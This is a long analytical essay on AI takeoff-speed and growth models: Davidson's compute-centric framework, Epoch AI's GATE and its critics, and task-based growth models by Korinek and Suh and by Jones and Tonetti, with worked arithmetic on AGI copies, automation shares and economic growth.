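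Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used the online version of the FTM and found that strong enough crowding eliminates the explosive growth. He had the impression that this required values that don't match what economists observe, but added that a hundred million disembodied workers would be an unusual case.

A few months after publishing the report, Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, was more cautious. He called tenfold faster software progress a real possibility, but by no means guaranteed. Many economists had told him to expect bottlenecks, and on an extreme version of their view, no amount of cognitive labour would speed up progress more than two or three times. That makes a large difference to what a year could bring:

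| Speed-up in software progress | Doubling time, if people alone take 1 year | Efficiency gain in a year | Doubling time, if people alone take 2.5 years | Efficiency gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 4 times | 15 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 4 months | 8 times | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 1,000 times | 3 months | 16 times |

These gains would follow if every doubling took as long as the first. Later doublings could be quicker, because better software lets the same chips run more AGIs, which then do more research. Davidson thinks the extra research would more likely than not outweigh the growing difficulty of research until AI's total cognitive output had risen by several orders of magnitude.

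### Ten trillion AGIs

A tenfold increase in research labour is a modest assumption given how many AGIs there could be. The chips that trained the first AGI can afterwards run a great many copies:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (seconds of training × FLOP per second to run one copy)

Davidson's best guesses are 10^36 FLOP for training an AGI and 10^16 FLOP per second for running one copy, both with 2020 algorithms. A four-month training run lasts about 10^7 seconds, so the formula gives 10^13 copies. This matches his figure of about ten trillion AGIs, or more than a thousand for every person alive. The *Takeoff speeds report* elsewhere uses 10^17 FLOP per second as its central estimate for running an AGI, which would give one trillion copies.

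The number of copies depends mostly on how hard AGI is to train. With the same four months and 10^16 FLOP per second, the formula gives:

| Training requirement | AGIs on all the training chips | AGIs on a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^32 FLOP | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 10^36 FLOP | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |

The *Takeoff speeds report* considers a 10^32 FLOP case in which a tenth of the training chips run AGIs that do software research. It assumes 20,000 good human researchers and a doubling of software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of AGI, cumulative research has grown a hundredfold, so the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. With 100 million AGIs, that work takes 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The report gives about a month, which is longer than its inputs imply.

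The hundredfold increase could be too low. It comes from research effort growing at 23 percent a year for 20 years, roughly the report's forecast for human researchers. In the FTM, AI does a large part of the research before AGI arrives, which would use up more of the easy improvements. If cumulative research had grown a thousandfold, the first doubling would take about five months. But the report guesses that an AGI would be about 60 times as productive in research as a person, since it could run faster, never sleep and be a copy of the best AGI available. That would cut the five months to a few days, if so many workers didn't hinder each other.

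In his talk, Davidson also considers the possibility that the first AGI might need a thousand passes through its network to match one second of a researcher's thought. In his example, the training chips can do 40 million passes a second, so this would lower the estimate further, to the equivalent of 40,000 researchers. That is still far more than the hundreds of people who, by his count, were then working on the most advanced systems at the leading labs.

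The *Takeoff speeds report* also tracks when the world could run ten billion AGIs, which it treats as the point where AI's collective cognitive abilities significantly exceed humanity's. In the FTM, this typically happens within two years of training the first AGI. If training requires 10^36 FLOP, there is already enough computing to run a thousand times that many when the first AGI is trained. There is a wait only if AGI is easier to train. At 10^32 FLOP, the training chips can run only a billion copies, and running the other nine billion requires more chips or better software.

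Davidson warns that if training AGI takes less than about 10^28 FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. At 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the training chips can run only 10,000 AGIs, half the number of human researchers in the report's example. If each AGI does the work of one person, research labour rises by 50 percent instead of tenfold. However, if each did the work of 60 people, 10,000 of them would multiply research labour about thirtyfold. Developers could also use more than a tenth of their chips to run AGIs.

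### The growth of physical compute

The supply of computing would also grow quickly. Davidson expects AI to do a significant fraction of chip research years before AGI, and to help companies produce more chips in their factories or build new factories faster. Ten years before full automation, the simulation's median doubling time for computing per dollar is 3.1 years. It falls to 1.2 years with two years to go, and to under four months with one year to go.

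Factories still have to make the new chips, and Davidson's estimate of how much AI would help them is partly a judgement call. In the simulation, chip production speeds up only as much as the whole economy does, which the *Takeoff speeds report* describes as conservative because demand for chips would be so strong.

Davidson also warns that chip research may have become much harder by then, or may have to wait for physical experiments. If companies are slow to adopt AI, AGI could arrive before earlier systems have done much to improve hardware. Because new chip factories take years to build, most of the progress within a single year would have to come from software.

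### Harder research, costly experiments and long training runs

Davidson names three barriers to such rapid software progress. Improvements may have become much harder to find, research may have to wait for expensive experiments, and developers may have to repeat training runs that last months. He still expects superintelligence within a year "even with these barriers", but doesn't calculate how much time they would add. His talk at Anthropic explains in more detail how AGIs might get around the barriers.

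If research gets harder quickly enough, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last. Davidson replies that progress could still be ten times as fast for a while. How much that achieves depends on whether the AGI workforce keeps growing. Suppose AGIs raise research effort tenfold and their number then stays fixed. If efficiency had been doubling every year, and each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, as the FTM assumes, the next doubling takes seven weeks. Over the year, efficiency improves about tenfold, compared with a thousandfold if the initial pace had continued.

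Many improvements to algorithms make AI more capable only when developers train a new system with them. Davidson concedes that this retraining would slow progress a lot. But a developer whose software had become 10,000 times as efficient could train for one month instead of three and still get more than 3,000 times as much effective compute as before. This reply assumes that researchers can find improvements that large without long training runs along the way.

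He also points to improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools, and fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that often takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. In a particular domain, one such improvement can often help as much as five times more training compute, and sometimes 20 times more. These gains could come quickly but might still not add up to a system that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

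Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection. Machine learning advances largely by trial and error, and a large experiment can take weeks or months no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. According to Astral Codex Ten, sceptics expect a few thousand of the hundred million AIs to do all the work that doesn't depend on a long training run or a new chip factory, while the rest sit idle.

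More labour could make experiments more productive, though. Davidson suggests that AGIs could find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as it has answered the question, and spend months of thought on the results. They could also run huge numbers of small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted a GPT model's performance from runs with 10,000 times less compute.

A reader commenting on the transcript of Davidson's talk offered contrary evidence. Universities and open-source projects have far more contributors than the leading labs but seem to make less progress, presumably because they have less computing power. The comparison is loose because scattered volunteers can't coordinate the way copies of one AGI might, but there are few other examples of research with plenty of labour and little computing power.

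The FTM's short doubling times can't be used to answer these objections, because the simulation doesn't include delays for training new systems. The *Takeoff speeds report* says in a footnote that it also omits bottlenecks from experiments. The FTM may still capture part of the problem, since it counts computing as an input to software research.

### How far away superintelligence is

Davidson calculated the three-year takeoff by estimating a distance in effective compute and dividing it by a speed. For superintelligence, he estimated only the speed and didn't derive how many doublings of software separate it from AGI.

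The closest Davidson comes is a comparison in the talk. Epoch AI had estimated that training algorithms were improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a year of progress at ten times that rate would make them 10,000 times as efficient. He likens this to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in one year, except that it would start from a system that can already do all the research at a leading lab. The gain is also as large as his estimate of the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. A second gain of that size would probably make AI much more capable, but his model can't be used to estimate how much more, because it includes no tasks harder than the ones people do.

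The number of AGIs doesn't establish how far superintelligence is from full automation either. Ten billion copies could outproduce humanity even if none of them were better than a good professional at any task. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges this and states Davidson's personal expectation that a single system better than people at nearly everything would follow very soon.

The unspecified distance between AGI and superintelligence can change the answer by years. Suppose software efficiency doubled every year before AGI, and AGI then speeds this up to a new constant rate. If superintelligence needs 100 times the efficiency, a tenfold speed-up takes eight months to reach it and a threefold speed-up takes a little over two years. If it needs 10,000 times, the same speed-ups take 16 months and more than four years. Less than a year is therefore plausible if AGI speeds up software progress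 at least tenfold and superintelligence is no more than about ten doublings away, or if later doublings come much faster than the first.

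## Epoch's GATE model

In the FTM, Davidson set by hand how fast spending on AI would grow once companies and governments recognized its value. Epoch AI's GATE, released in March 2025, calculates the spending instead. An imaginary planner foresees the whole future of the world economy and chooses each year's investments to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner spends many times more on AI than anyone does in reality, and much of the debate about GATE is over how to interpret this.

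GATE also covers more kinds of work than the FTM. Its tasks include everything people do for pay, from tax law to picking fruit, so full automation in this model means AI that could do every economic task.

### Compute, automation and production

GATE has three modules. The compute module turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy more chips, pay for research on better chips, or pay for research on better algorithms.

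The automation module splits effective compute between training AI and running it. All the training compute goes into one run that never ends, and the size of this run determines which tasks AI can do. The *GATE* paper defends this simplification by arguing that training budgets grow so quickly that recent training makes up most of the total. The compute for running AI supplies "digital workers", each of which does as much of one task as a person would. Harder tasks need more compute per worker. Epoch AI assumes 10^15 effective FLOP a year for the easiest task, based on early character-recognition software, and 10^24 for the hardest, about 30 times its figure for a human brain.

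The production module combines all this labour with machines and buildings:

output = constant × (combined labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

GATE adds human and digital labor together within each task. It combines tasks using the constant-elasticity function with ρ at −0.65, so its tasks are slightly more complementary than Davidson's. Users can add a third input in fixed supply, such as land, but it has no effect by default. The planner reinvests part of the output in chips, research and ordinary capital.

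### What the planner wants

The planner chooses the path of investment that maximises

welfare = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person and n is population growth, 0.25 percent a year. The discount rate β is 5 percent, so the planner cares about 5 percent less for each year of delay. The parameter η, set at 1.45, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth only about 37 percent as much to them as before.

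Both parameters give the planner a reason to consume now, since the future is distant and people will be richer by then. The planner still invests heavily because the returns to full automation are so high.

Every year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. Because no formula gives the best plan, Epoch AI's software starts from a guess covering 160 years and repeatedly adjusts it to raise welfare. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a later article, calls the procedure clunky and counts more than forty parameters.

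GATE's planner has perfect foresight. It knows from the first day that AI will eventually be able to do every task and how much compute that will take, so it starts spending long before AI generates much revenue. GATE therefore needs no wake-up like the one in the FTM.

### The price of hurrying

Steep costs keep the planner from buying all the chips at once. With Epoch AI's default settings, the average price of new computing, relative to its price without any rush, is

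[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8x

where x is the amount of computing added per year as a fraction of what already exists.

| Computing added per year, relative to the existing stock | Price relative to no rush |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |
| 300% | 100 times |

The first row only keeps the stock constant, because 30 percent of the chips wear out each year. Tripling the pace from 100 percent to 300 percent takes thirty times the money. Epoch AI chose the exponent of four by judgement. It is higher than the exponent of two for ordinary capital because chip factories depend on specialised machines and materials that are harder to get quickly.

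Research also gets less out of each additional dollar. For both chips and algorithms, the model uses

growth in efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × (remaining share of the way to the limit)

The constant θ makes progress in the first year match recent progress. Since λ is 0.14, spending ten times as much on software research makes progress only 38 percent faster. The last term slows progress as algorithms approach their technical limit, which Epoch AI sets at 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency. It cuts growth in half when algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, which is halfway to the limit in orders of magnitude, and to a quarter at 1,000 times.

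Epoch AI's documents give different values for the returns to research, λ divided by φ. The online documentation lists 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for algorithms, the same as Davidson's values. The paper's exponents imply about 1.8 and 0.44, because the paper lowers λ to account for research becoming more expensive but doesn't change φ. Epoch AI counts these returns among the model's most important parameters, so the threefold difference matters.

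The limit of 10,000 is also highly speculative, according to Epoch AI, which considers anything from 100 to 10^12 possible. One of its arguments is that algorithms had improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and could well do so again.

### From effective compute to tasks

GATE connects compute to automation with a line in three pieces. If C is the effective compute of the training run, adjusted for the use of extra thinking time, then AI can do

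- 10 percent of tasks if C is below about 10^30.6
- 10 percent + 90 percent × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) ÷ 5.9 if C is between 10^30.6 and 10^36.5
- 100 percent of tasks if C is above 10^36.5.

The upper end is the training requirement that Epoch AI took from Cotra. Epoch AI included the 10 percent at the bottom so that running AI has some value when the simulation starts. It chose this share partly because, in its production function, 10 percent corresponds to the roughly 0.1 percent of world output that went to computing in the 2000s.

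The gap between the two ends follows from a parameter called the gap fraction, which is the share of the remaining distance over which AI takes over additional tasks. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7, and the default gap fraction is 55 percent:

distance to full automation = 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 OOMs

gap = 0.55 × 10.8 ≈ 5.9 OOMs

Each order of magnitude of compute inside the gap adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated. AI automates 20 percent of tasks at around 10^31.2 FLOP, and full automation takes another 5.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess for the distance from 20 percent to full automation was four orders of magnitude.

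Epoch AI concedes that the evidence for the gap fraction is weak. It reasoned that training runs would reach about 10^30.5 FLOP after a decade of growth at recent rates, and noted that several studies expect AI could take over a substantial amount of work within a decade.

In GATE, AI can make up for less training by using up to 100,000 times more compute when it runs. Every two OOMs of extra runtime compute replace one OOM of training compute, so the full increase is worth 2.5 OOMs, and AI can do the last task once the training run itself reaches 10^34. But a single digital worker doing the hardest task would then need 10^29 effective FLOP a year, ten times Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025. People might therefore keep doing such a task for years after AI becomes able to do it.

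Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, wondered whether including this kind of thinking time made any difference to the results. The default numbers suggest that it makes a large one:

| From the largest run of 2025 to full automation | Without extra thinking time | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth needed in the training run | 10.8 OOMs | 8.3 OOMs |
| Most that software can contribute | 4 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
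| Least that physical computing must contribute | 6.8 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs |
| Physical FLOP in the run, with software at its limit | 10^32.5 | 10^30 |
| Cost of 2025 chips that could do this in a year | $320 trillion | $1 trillion |

The last row excludes the cost of hurrying. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the planner could almost afford the run with the extra thinking time, but would have to wait for much better chips without it. These costs are minimums, since software approaches its limit ever more slowly. If algorithms are only 1,000 times as efficient at the time of the run, both costs are ten times higher.

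Physical computing has to supply at least 1.9 of the gap's 5.9 OOMs, and more if algorithms have already used up some of their potential by the start of the gap. This can come from more chips or from better ones, and Epoch AI thinks better chips could eventually deliver 100,000 times as much computing per dollar. *GATE* leaves out a possible obstacle that its developers mention, which is the delay in moving data between chips. According to work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, these delays could severely limit training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even the smaller run in the table falls in that range.

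### A 2020 requirement in 2025 units

Cotra estimates the number of operations required with 2020 algorithms. GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so one of its effective FLOP is equivalent to more than one of hers. The same requirement should therefore be smaller in GATE's units, but neither the paper nor the documentation mentions a conversion.

The size of the correction depends on how fast algorithms improved in between. GATE assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months in 2025. Five years at that pace make algorithms 13 times as efficient and lower the requirement to about 10^35.4. The paper also cites a doubling time of eight months for language models, which gives a factor of about 180 and a requirement of 10^34.2. With the gap fraction still at 55 percent, the gap shrinks from 5.9 OOMs to 5.3 or 4.7.

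Full automation therefore looks harder in GATE than it should on Epoch AI's own premises. A higher number might be right for another reason: Cotra's estimate was for AI that transforms the economy, which might not need to do every physical job. But Epoch AI doesn't make that argument. Either way, the correction is small compared with the range Epoch AI considers plausible, from 10^33 to 10^41.

### Results

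Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* reports three main results. Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when the post was published. While AI is taking over tasks, the world economy grows roughly 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent. And even if research has modest returns, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

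With the default settings, events move faster than this summary suggests. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), a follow-up by two of the model's developers, puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024. In the model, world output then grows by 23 percent in 2027. Annual growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and growth passes 30 percent when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of them.

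The investment is so large because full automation would let AI produce much of the value that workers now create. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner may consider $25 trillion well spent if it brings full automation forward by even a year.

The growth figures depend on how quickly the planner gets through the first tasks. Suppose AI goes from 10 percent of tasks to 30 percent, digital workers are plentiful, and people move to the tasks that remain. The combined labour of people and AI then increases by a factor of

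(0.9 ÷ 0.7)^(1 + 1/0.65) ≈ 1.9

With the same amount of capital, output rises by a factor of 1.9^0.65, or about 1.5. If that increase takes 18 months, the economy grows by about 32 percent a year. If it takes ten years, growth is about 4 percent a year, or nearly 7 percent if capital keeps up with output.

Potlogea and Ho say they were surprised that growth could be so fast so far from full automation, and they conclude that bottlenecks from the remaining tasks are weaker than sceptics believe. The calculation suggests a narrower conclusion, that the bottlenecks don't prevent a large gain, but the gain produces explosive growth only if the world spends at roughly the planner's pace.

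That pace is much faster than the trend Epoch AI used to set the gap fraction. On that trend, training runs would take about ten years to reach the size at which AI begins to take over more work. Under the planner's choices, they seem to reach it in about two, since growth is already 23 percent in 2027.

### How long from 20 to 100 percent

Epoch AI hasn't stated how many years GATE takes to go from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating 100 percent. The closest it comes is in the launch post, which says the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as AI automates more of the economy.

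The online version, in which anyone can change the parameters and see the resulting curves, allows a rough estimate. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried it for their podcast, and in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025) they put full automation at around 2035 or 2040 with the default settings. If growth of 23 percent in 2027 means that AI can do about 30 percent of tasks by then, the remaining 70 percent take another 8 to 13 years. On this reading, GATE's takeoff lasts about three or four times as long as Davidson's median of three years, despite the planner's enormous budget. The wider gap explains some of the difference, and the low limit on software and the weak response of research to money probably contribute too.

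When Fradkin lowered the gap fraction from 55 to 40 percent, the surge in growth came in 2028 instead of 2027, and full automation came somewhat later. Davidson had found the same pattern in the FTM. Fradkin thought it suspicious that a number nobody can estimate mattered so much.

Benzell set the training requirement to 10^41 FLOP, the highest the website allows. This delayed full automation to the second half of the century, but the simulated world economy still grew by 10 percent in 2030. He could not find any setting that avoided a takeoff, and he objected that a model for exploring scenarios should be able to produce such a scenario.

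### Cautious investors and stranded workers

Epoch AI also thought the default results were too aggressive. It built three optional add-ons to make the simulation less extreme. They account for investors' uncertainty, workers who can't easily move between jobs, and research whose benefits go partly to people who didn't fund it.

The first add-on removes the planner's certainty that AI will eventually do everything. Users list several possible ceilings on automation and give each a probability. In Epoch AI's example, investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will stop at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it will automate them all. Once AI passes half, they discard the first possibility. Under the paper's rule, the other two then have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The documentation instead divides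 the discarded probability evenly, which gives 55 and 45 percent.

The highest ceiling on the list is always the true one, so although investors may hesitate, they eventually learn that the optimists were right. The add-on can therefore show how doubt delays spending, but not what happens if the world spends trillions of dollars on automation that never arrives.

The labour add-on assumes that every worker can do only one task and stops working when AI takes it over, whereas GATE otherwise lets workers move freely to other tasks. In the earlier example, where AI went from 10 to 30 percent of tasks, output rises by 29 percent instead of 51 percent if nobody can move. Both assumptions are extreme, and the truth is presumably somewhere in between, but Epoch AI left out intermediate cases because the planner would then have to account for the timing of future automation when assigning people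 to jobs.

The research add-on reduces the returns the planner sees, since a company that pays for a discovery can't keep competitors from benefiting. When Potlogea and Ho used it alone, investment in 2025 barely changed. This may be because it applies only to research, while most of the early money goes into chips. Adding investor uncertainty, with a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, lowered that year's investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

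With all three add-ons switched on, the world economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. That is about as fast as the most successful East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive, meaning more than 30 percent a year, around full automation.

The add-on for research covers only benefits that investors don't capture. Some of the harms of AI research, such as those from accidents or weapons, also fall on other people. A planner who counted those harms might prefer to go more slowly, and Potlogea and Ho agree that the harms weigh against investing more.

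### The dispute over 2027

Benzell and Fradkin each gave a probability of about one in a thousand to growth above 20 percent in 2027. They doubted the AI less than they doubted that everything else could change in time. For world output to grow by a quarter in a year, industries, including mining, cleaning and house building, have to produce a quarter more on average. Benzell supposed that AI could immediately do every job that people can do remotely, which he took to be about 25 percent of all work. Even then, he thought, AI would have to take over essentially all of those jobs by 2027 for growth to be that high, because the world couldn't build the robots for physical work in time.

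Epoch AI accepts part of this in its launch post, acknowledging that GATE treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task, though many tasks would require robots or other equipment. Potlogea and Ho call 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the early years of a simulation can look nothing like the present because the planner makes the best choices rather than the ones investors actually make.

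Benzell wanted to remove the planner's saving decisions from the model. Actual saving depends on government deficits, rivalry between countries and who receives the income. If AI moves most income from workers to owners of capital, total saving depends on whether the owners save more or less than the workers did. While Epoch AI was still developing the model, he had advised it to let users set the saving rate. That would have made GATE more like the FTM, with the saving rate assumed rather than calculated, but it would also have let users rule out a jump to a quarter of world output.

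He also found it absurd to use one number for how well any task can replace any other. There is no obvious way to measure how easily more hedge trimming makes up for less coffee making. He recommended choosing a very low ρ, because a few tasks that nothing can replace could hold back the economy even if most tasks are easy to replace. Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration within the first five years of the simulation.

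A fixed ρ also can't represent changes in how people and AI work together. AI that handles routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, then get good enough to replace them. The *GATE* paper lists this among the model's limitations. The model leaves out new kinds of work that people might invent, so a falling share of work for people follows from its assumptions.

Other omissions make GATE's forecasts too conservative. In the model, AI improves chips and algorithms but doesn't invent better medicines or more efficient factories, because the constant in the production function is fixed. Benzell and Fradkin also criticised this. Epoch AI left such inventions out partly because including them would make growth head towards infinity for many parameter values, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve.

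Potlogea and Ho note that critics attack the model from both sides, and they argue for moderate confidence that AI could cause explosive growth. They are reluctant to add more bottlenecks, because at some point they would only be forcing the model to give a more familiar answer. That worry is reasonable, but errors in opposite directions needn't cancel out. The planner's budget for 2025 was more than a hundred times what companies had spent the year before, and Potlogea and Ho can't say which missing factor explains most of the difference. Until somebody can, the dates in GATE's default run are weak evidence of when AI will reach any given share of tasks. The link between the speed of automation and economic growth is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the planner being right about how much to spend.

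### Why the model stops at full automation

In GATE, a larger training run is valuable mainly because it lets AI do more tasks. It also lets AI do hard tasks with less compute, but that benefit ends once training can replace all the extra thinking time. Epoch AI says that training compute falls to zero after AI can do every task in the model, but adds that in reality there may be valuable tasks beyond human ability, for which training would still be worthwhile.

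As in the FTM, more compute adds digital workers, each equal to one person, but can't make AI better than people at a task. The model includes no tasks that people can't do, so no point in the simulation marks the arrival of superintelligence, and the planner has no reason to pursue it.

Greenblatt considered this the model's central failure. In his review, he praised how GATE models AI earning money and investors putting that money into chip factories. But he objected to "fatal assumptions" about the later stages of takeoff, which he thought amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The simulation's 95th percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely, and he doubted he could change the parameters to match his views.

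Two of Greenblatt's complaints concern chip production and research. AI might greatly speed up the construction of chip factories, or find a way around the existing supply chain, but in GATE the cost of expanding quickly follows the same formula however capable AI becomes. GATE also doesn't model AI researchers explicitly. Instead, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on how much is spent on research. The *GATE* paper argues that total spending is a sensible measure, particularly once AI begins to replace human researchers, and that users can adjust the returns. Greenblatt also noted that the model sets aside no compute for experiments, although he thought that AI companies were using more compute for research than for training or for serving customers.

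With the default returns, better AI can't set off a rapid burst of software progress. To make algorithms improve ten times as fast, the planner would have to spend about 14 million times as much on software research:

10^(1 ÷ 0.14) ≈ 14 million

Epoch AI estimates that software research cost $5 billion in 2025, so this would come to more than 600 times world output. Potlogea and Ho similarly conclude that software could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the economy grew by about 1,000 percent a year. This leaves no realistic way to get the tenfold speed-up in Davidson's argument for superintelligence within a year of full automation.

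After full automation, digital workers and ordinary capital can both keep growing until they run into physical constraints, while the technology for combining them stays the same. According to the paper, growth in models of this kind often levels off at a high rate. Benzell thought the online version's figures for economic growth after full automation were no longer meaningful.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are poor both near full automation and after it. One likely reason is that the model's planner foresees when additional training will become worthless and can start moving compute to other uses before then. A company hoping to build something smarter than people would have no reason to do this.

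## Growth models in which the hardest tasks set the pace

In both the FTM and GATE, the hardest task needs a finite amount of compute, so full automation comes once the world can afford that much. Some growth economists leave open whether full automation ever comes. They focus on the last few tasks, which limit output when tasks are complementary. Their models contain no training runs and little detail about chips, but they show how much of the case for a short takeoff depends on assuming that the list of tasks is finite.

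### A line of tasks that may never end

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) orders the tasks in human work by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers comes near the start, and walking over rough ground comes much later. The tasks are much smaller than anything in a job description, and they never change. A new job such as prompt engineering only recombines old tasks like deciding what one wants, reading an answer and judging it.

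An automation index divides the line of tasks in two. People and machines are interchangeable on every task below the index, and only people can do the tasks above it. The index grows exponentially at a fixed rate, so AI doesn't speed up its own progress. The constant-elasticity function, with ρ = −1, combines the tasks into output. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is lower when tasks are more complementary. It is 0.5 here and about 0.67 in Davidson's model.

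Task difficulty might have an upper limit, because a human brain performs only a finite amount of computation. Or it might have no limit, with fewer tasks at each higher level of difficulty but always some left. Society could also produce the second case by never letting machines work as judges or priests.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take their two dates for full automation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AI of this kind was 5 to 20 years away.

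| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never to zero | Grows about 2% a year | Grow almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Growth rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | The same, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
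| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but an endless tail remains | Takes off, then slows with automation | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The dates in the simulations are assumptions, so the simulations are not evidence about how long full automation takes. They do show how differently output and pay could behave before it is complete.

Wages collapse when labour stops being scarce compared with capital, which happens once machines can do a share of tasks equal to capital ÷ (capital + labour). The simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. If the share rises steadily to 100 percent over five years, it passes 82 percent in a little under three. New investment raises the threshold, which is how wages recover after the automation. A collapse in wages would therefore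 not show that full automation was close, or even that it was possible.

### Why the tail matters more than the speed of compute

When the line is endless, the share of tasks left for people after t years is

share left = (share left at the start) × e^(−λgt)

where g is the growth rate of the index and λ measures how quickly the tasks thin out. A small λ means a thick tail with many hard tasks. For business as usual, Korinek and Suh specify only the product λg, which they set at 1 percent a year. If the index follows Moore's law and doubles every two years, each tenfold increase in compute takes over about 6 percent of the remaining tasks. If it doubles every six months, as the compute in leading AI systems had been doing, each tenfold increase takes over less than 2 percent. The same slow automation is compatible with either, because a thicker tail can cancel out faster growth in compute.

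The next table compares three invented distributions, starting when AI can do 20 percent of tasks.

| How the remaining tasks are spread | Compute grows tenfold every | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 4 OOMs, then the line ends | year | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Evenly over 4 OOMs, then the line ends | two years | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Endlessly, with each OOM taking half of what is left | year | 3 | 6 | never |
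| Endlessly, with each OOM taking half of what is left | two years | 6 | 13 | never |
| Endlessly, with each OOM taking a tenth of what is left | year | 20 | 42 | never |
| Endlessly, with each OOM taking a tenth of what is left | two years | 39 | 83 | never |

If compute grows half as fast, the waiting times double, but whether the last column contains a number depends only on the tail of the distribution. The first two distributions look much alike until AI can do 90 percent of tasks, so experience with the easier tasks might not reveal which kind of tail the real distribution has.

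The line of tasks is probably finite, since people do all of them with finite brains. But if it ended 50 orders of magnitude of compute away, it would be endless for practical purposes, and a permanent law reserving some tasks for people would have the same effect. Davidson assumes a gap of four orders of magnitude and GATE assumes nearly six, so both place the end fairly close.

The tail also affects how fast output grows. If machines are plentiful and people move to the tasks that remain, Korinek and Suh's model implies that

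growth of output ≈ (fraction of the remaining tasks automated each year) ÷ (1 − σ)

Under business as usual, growth is 1 percent ÷ 0.5, or 2 percent a year, and it stays there even when people do only a hundredth of the tasks. If the line of tasks ends, a steady stream of newly automated tasks makes up a larger and larger fraction of those left, so growth rises sharply near the end. With the default settings, investment eventually limits long-run growth to 18 percent a year.

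### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure this process from past data. They call complementary tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3, which makes tasks much more complementary than in the other models. One of their reasons is that the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably spend a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

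In the model, machines and people each have their own productivity at every task, and firms use machines when

machine productivity ÷ human productivity ≥ cost of capital ÷ wage

When a task switches from people to machines, it costs the same either way, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines keep improving while people hardly improve at all.

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. It estimated that tasks in American private business were 33 percent automated in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Combined with official productivity data, this implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage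 points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

The 81 percent isn't comparable with Davidson's 20 percent because Jones and Tonetti count tasks that people already did decades ago, whereas Davidson counts cognitive work that people were still paid for in 2020. If AI automated a fifth of the work people still do, Jones and Tonetti's figure would rise only from 81 to about 85 percent.

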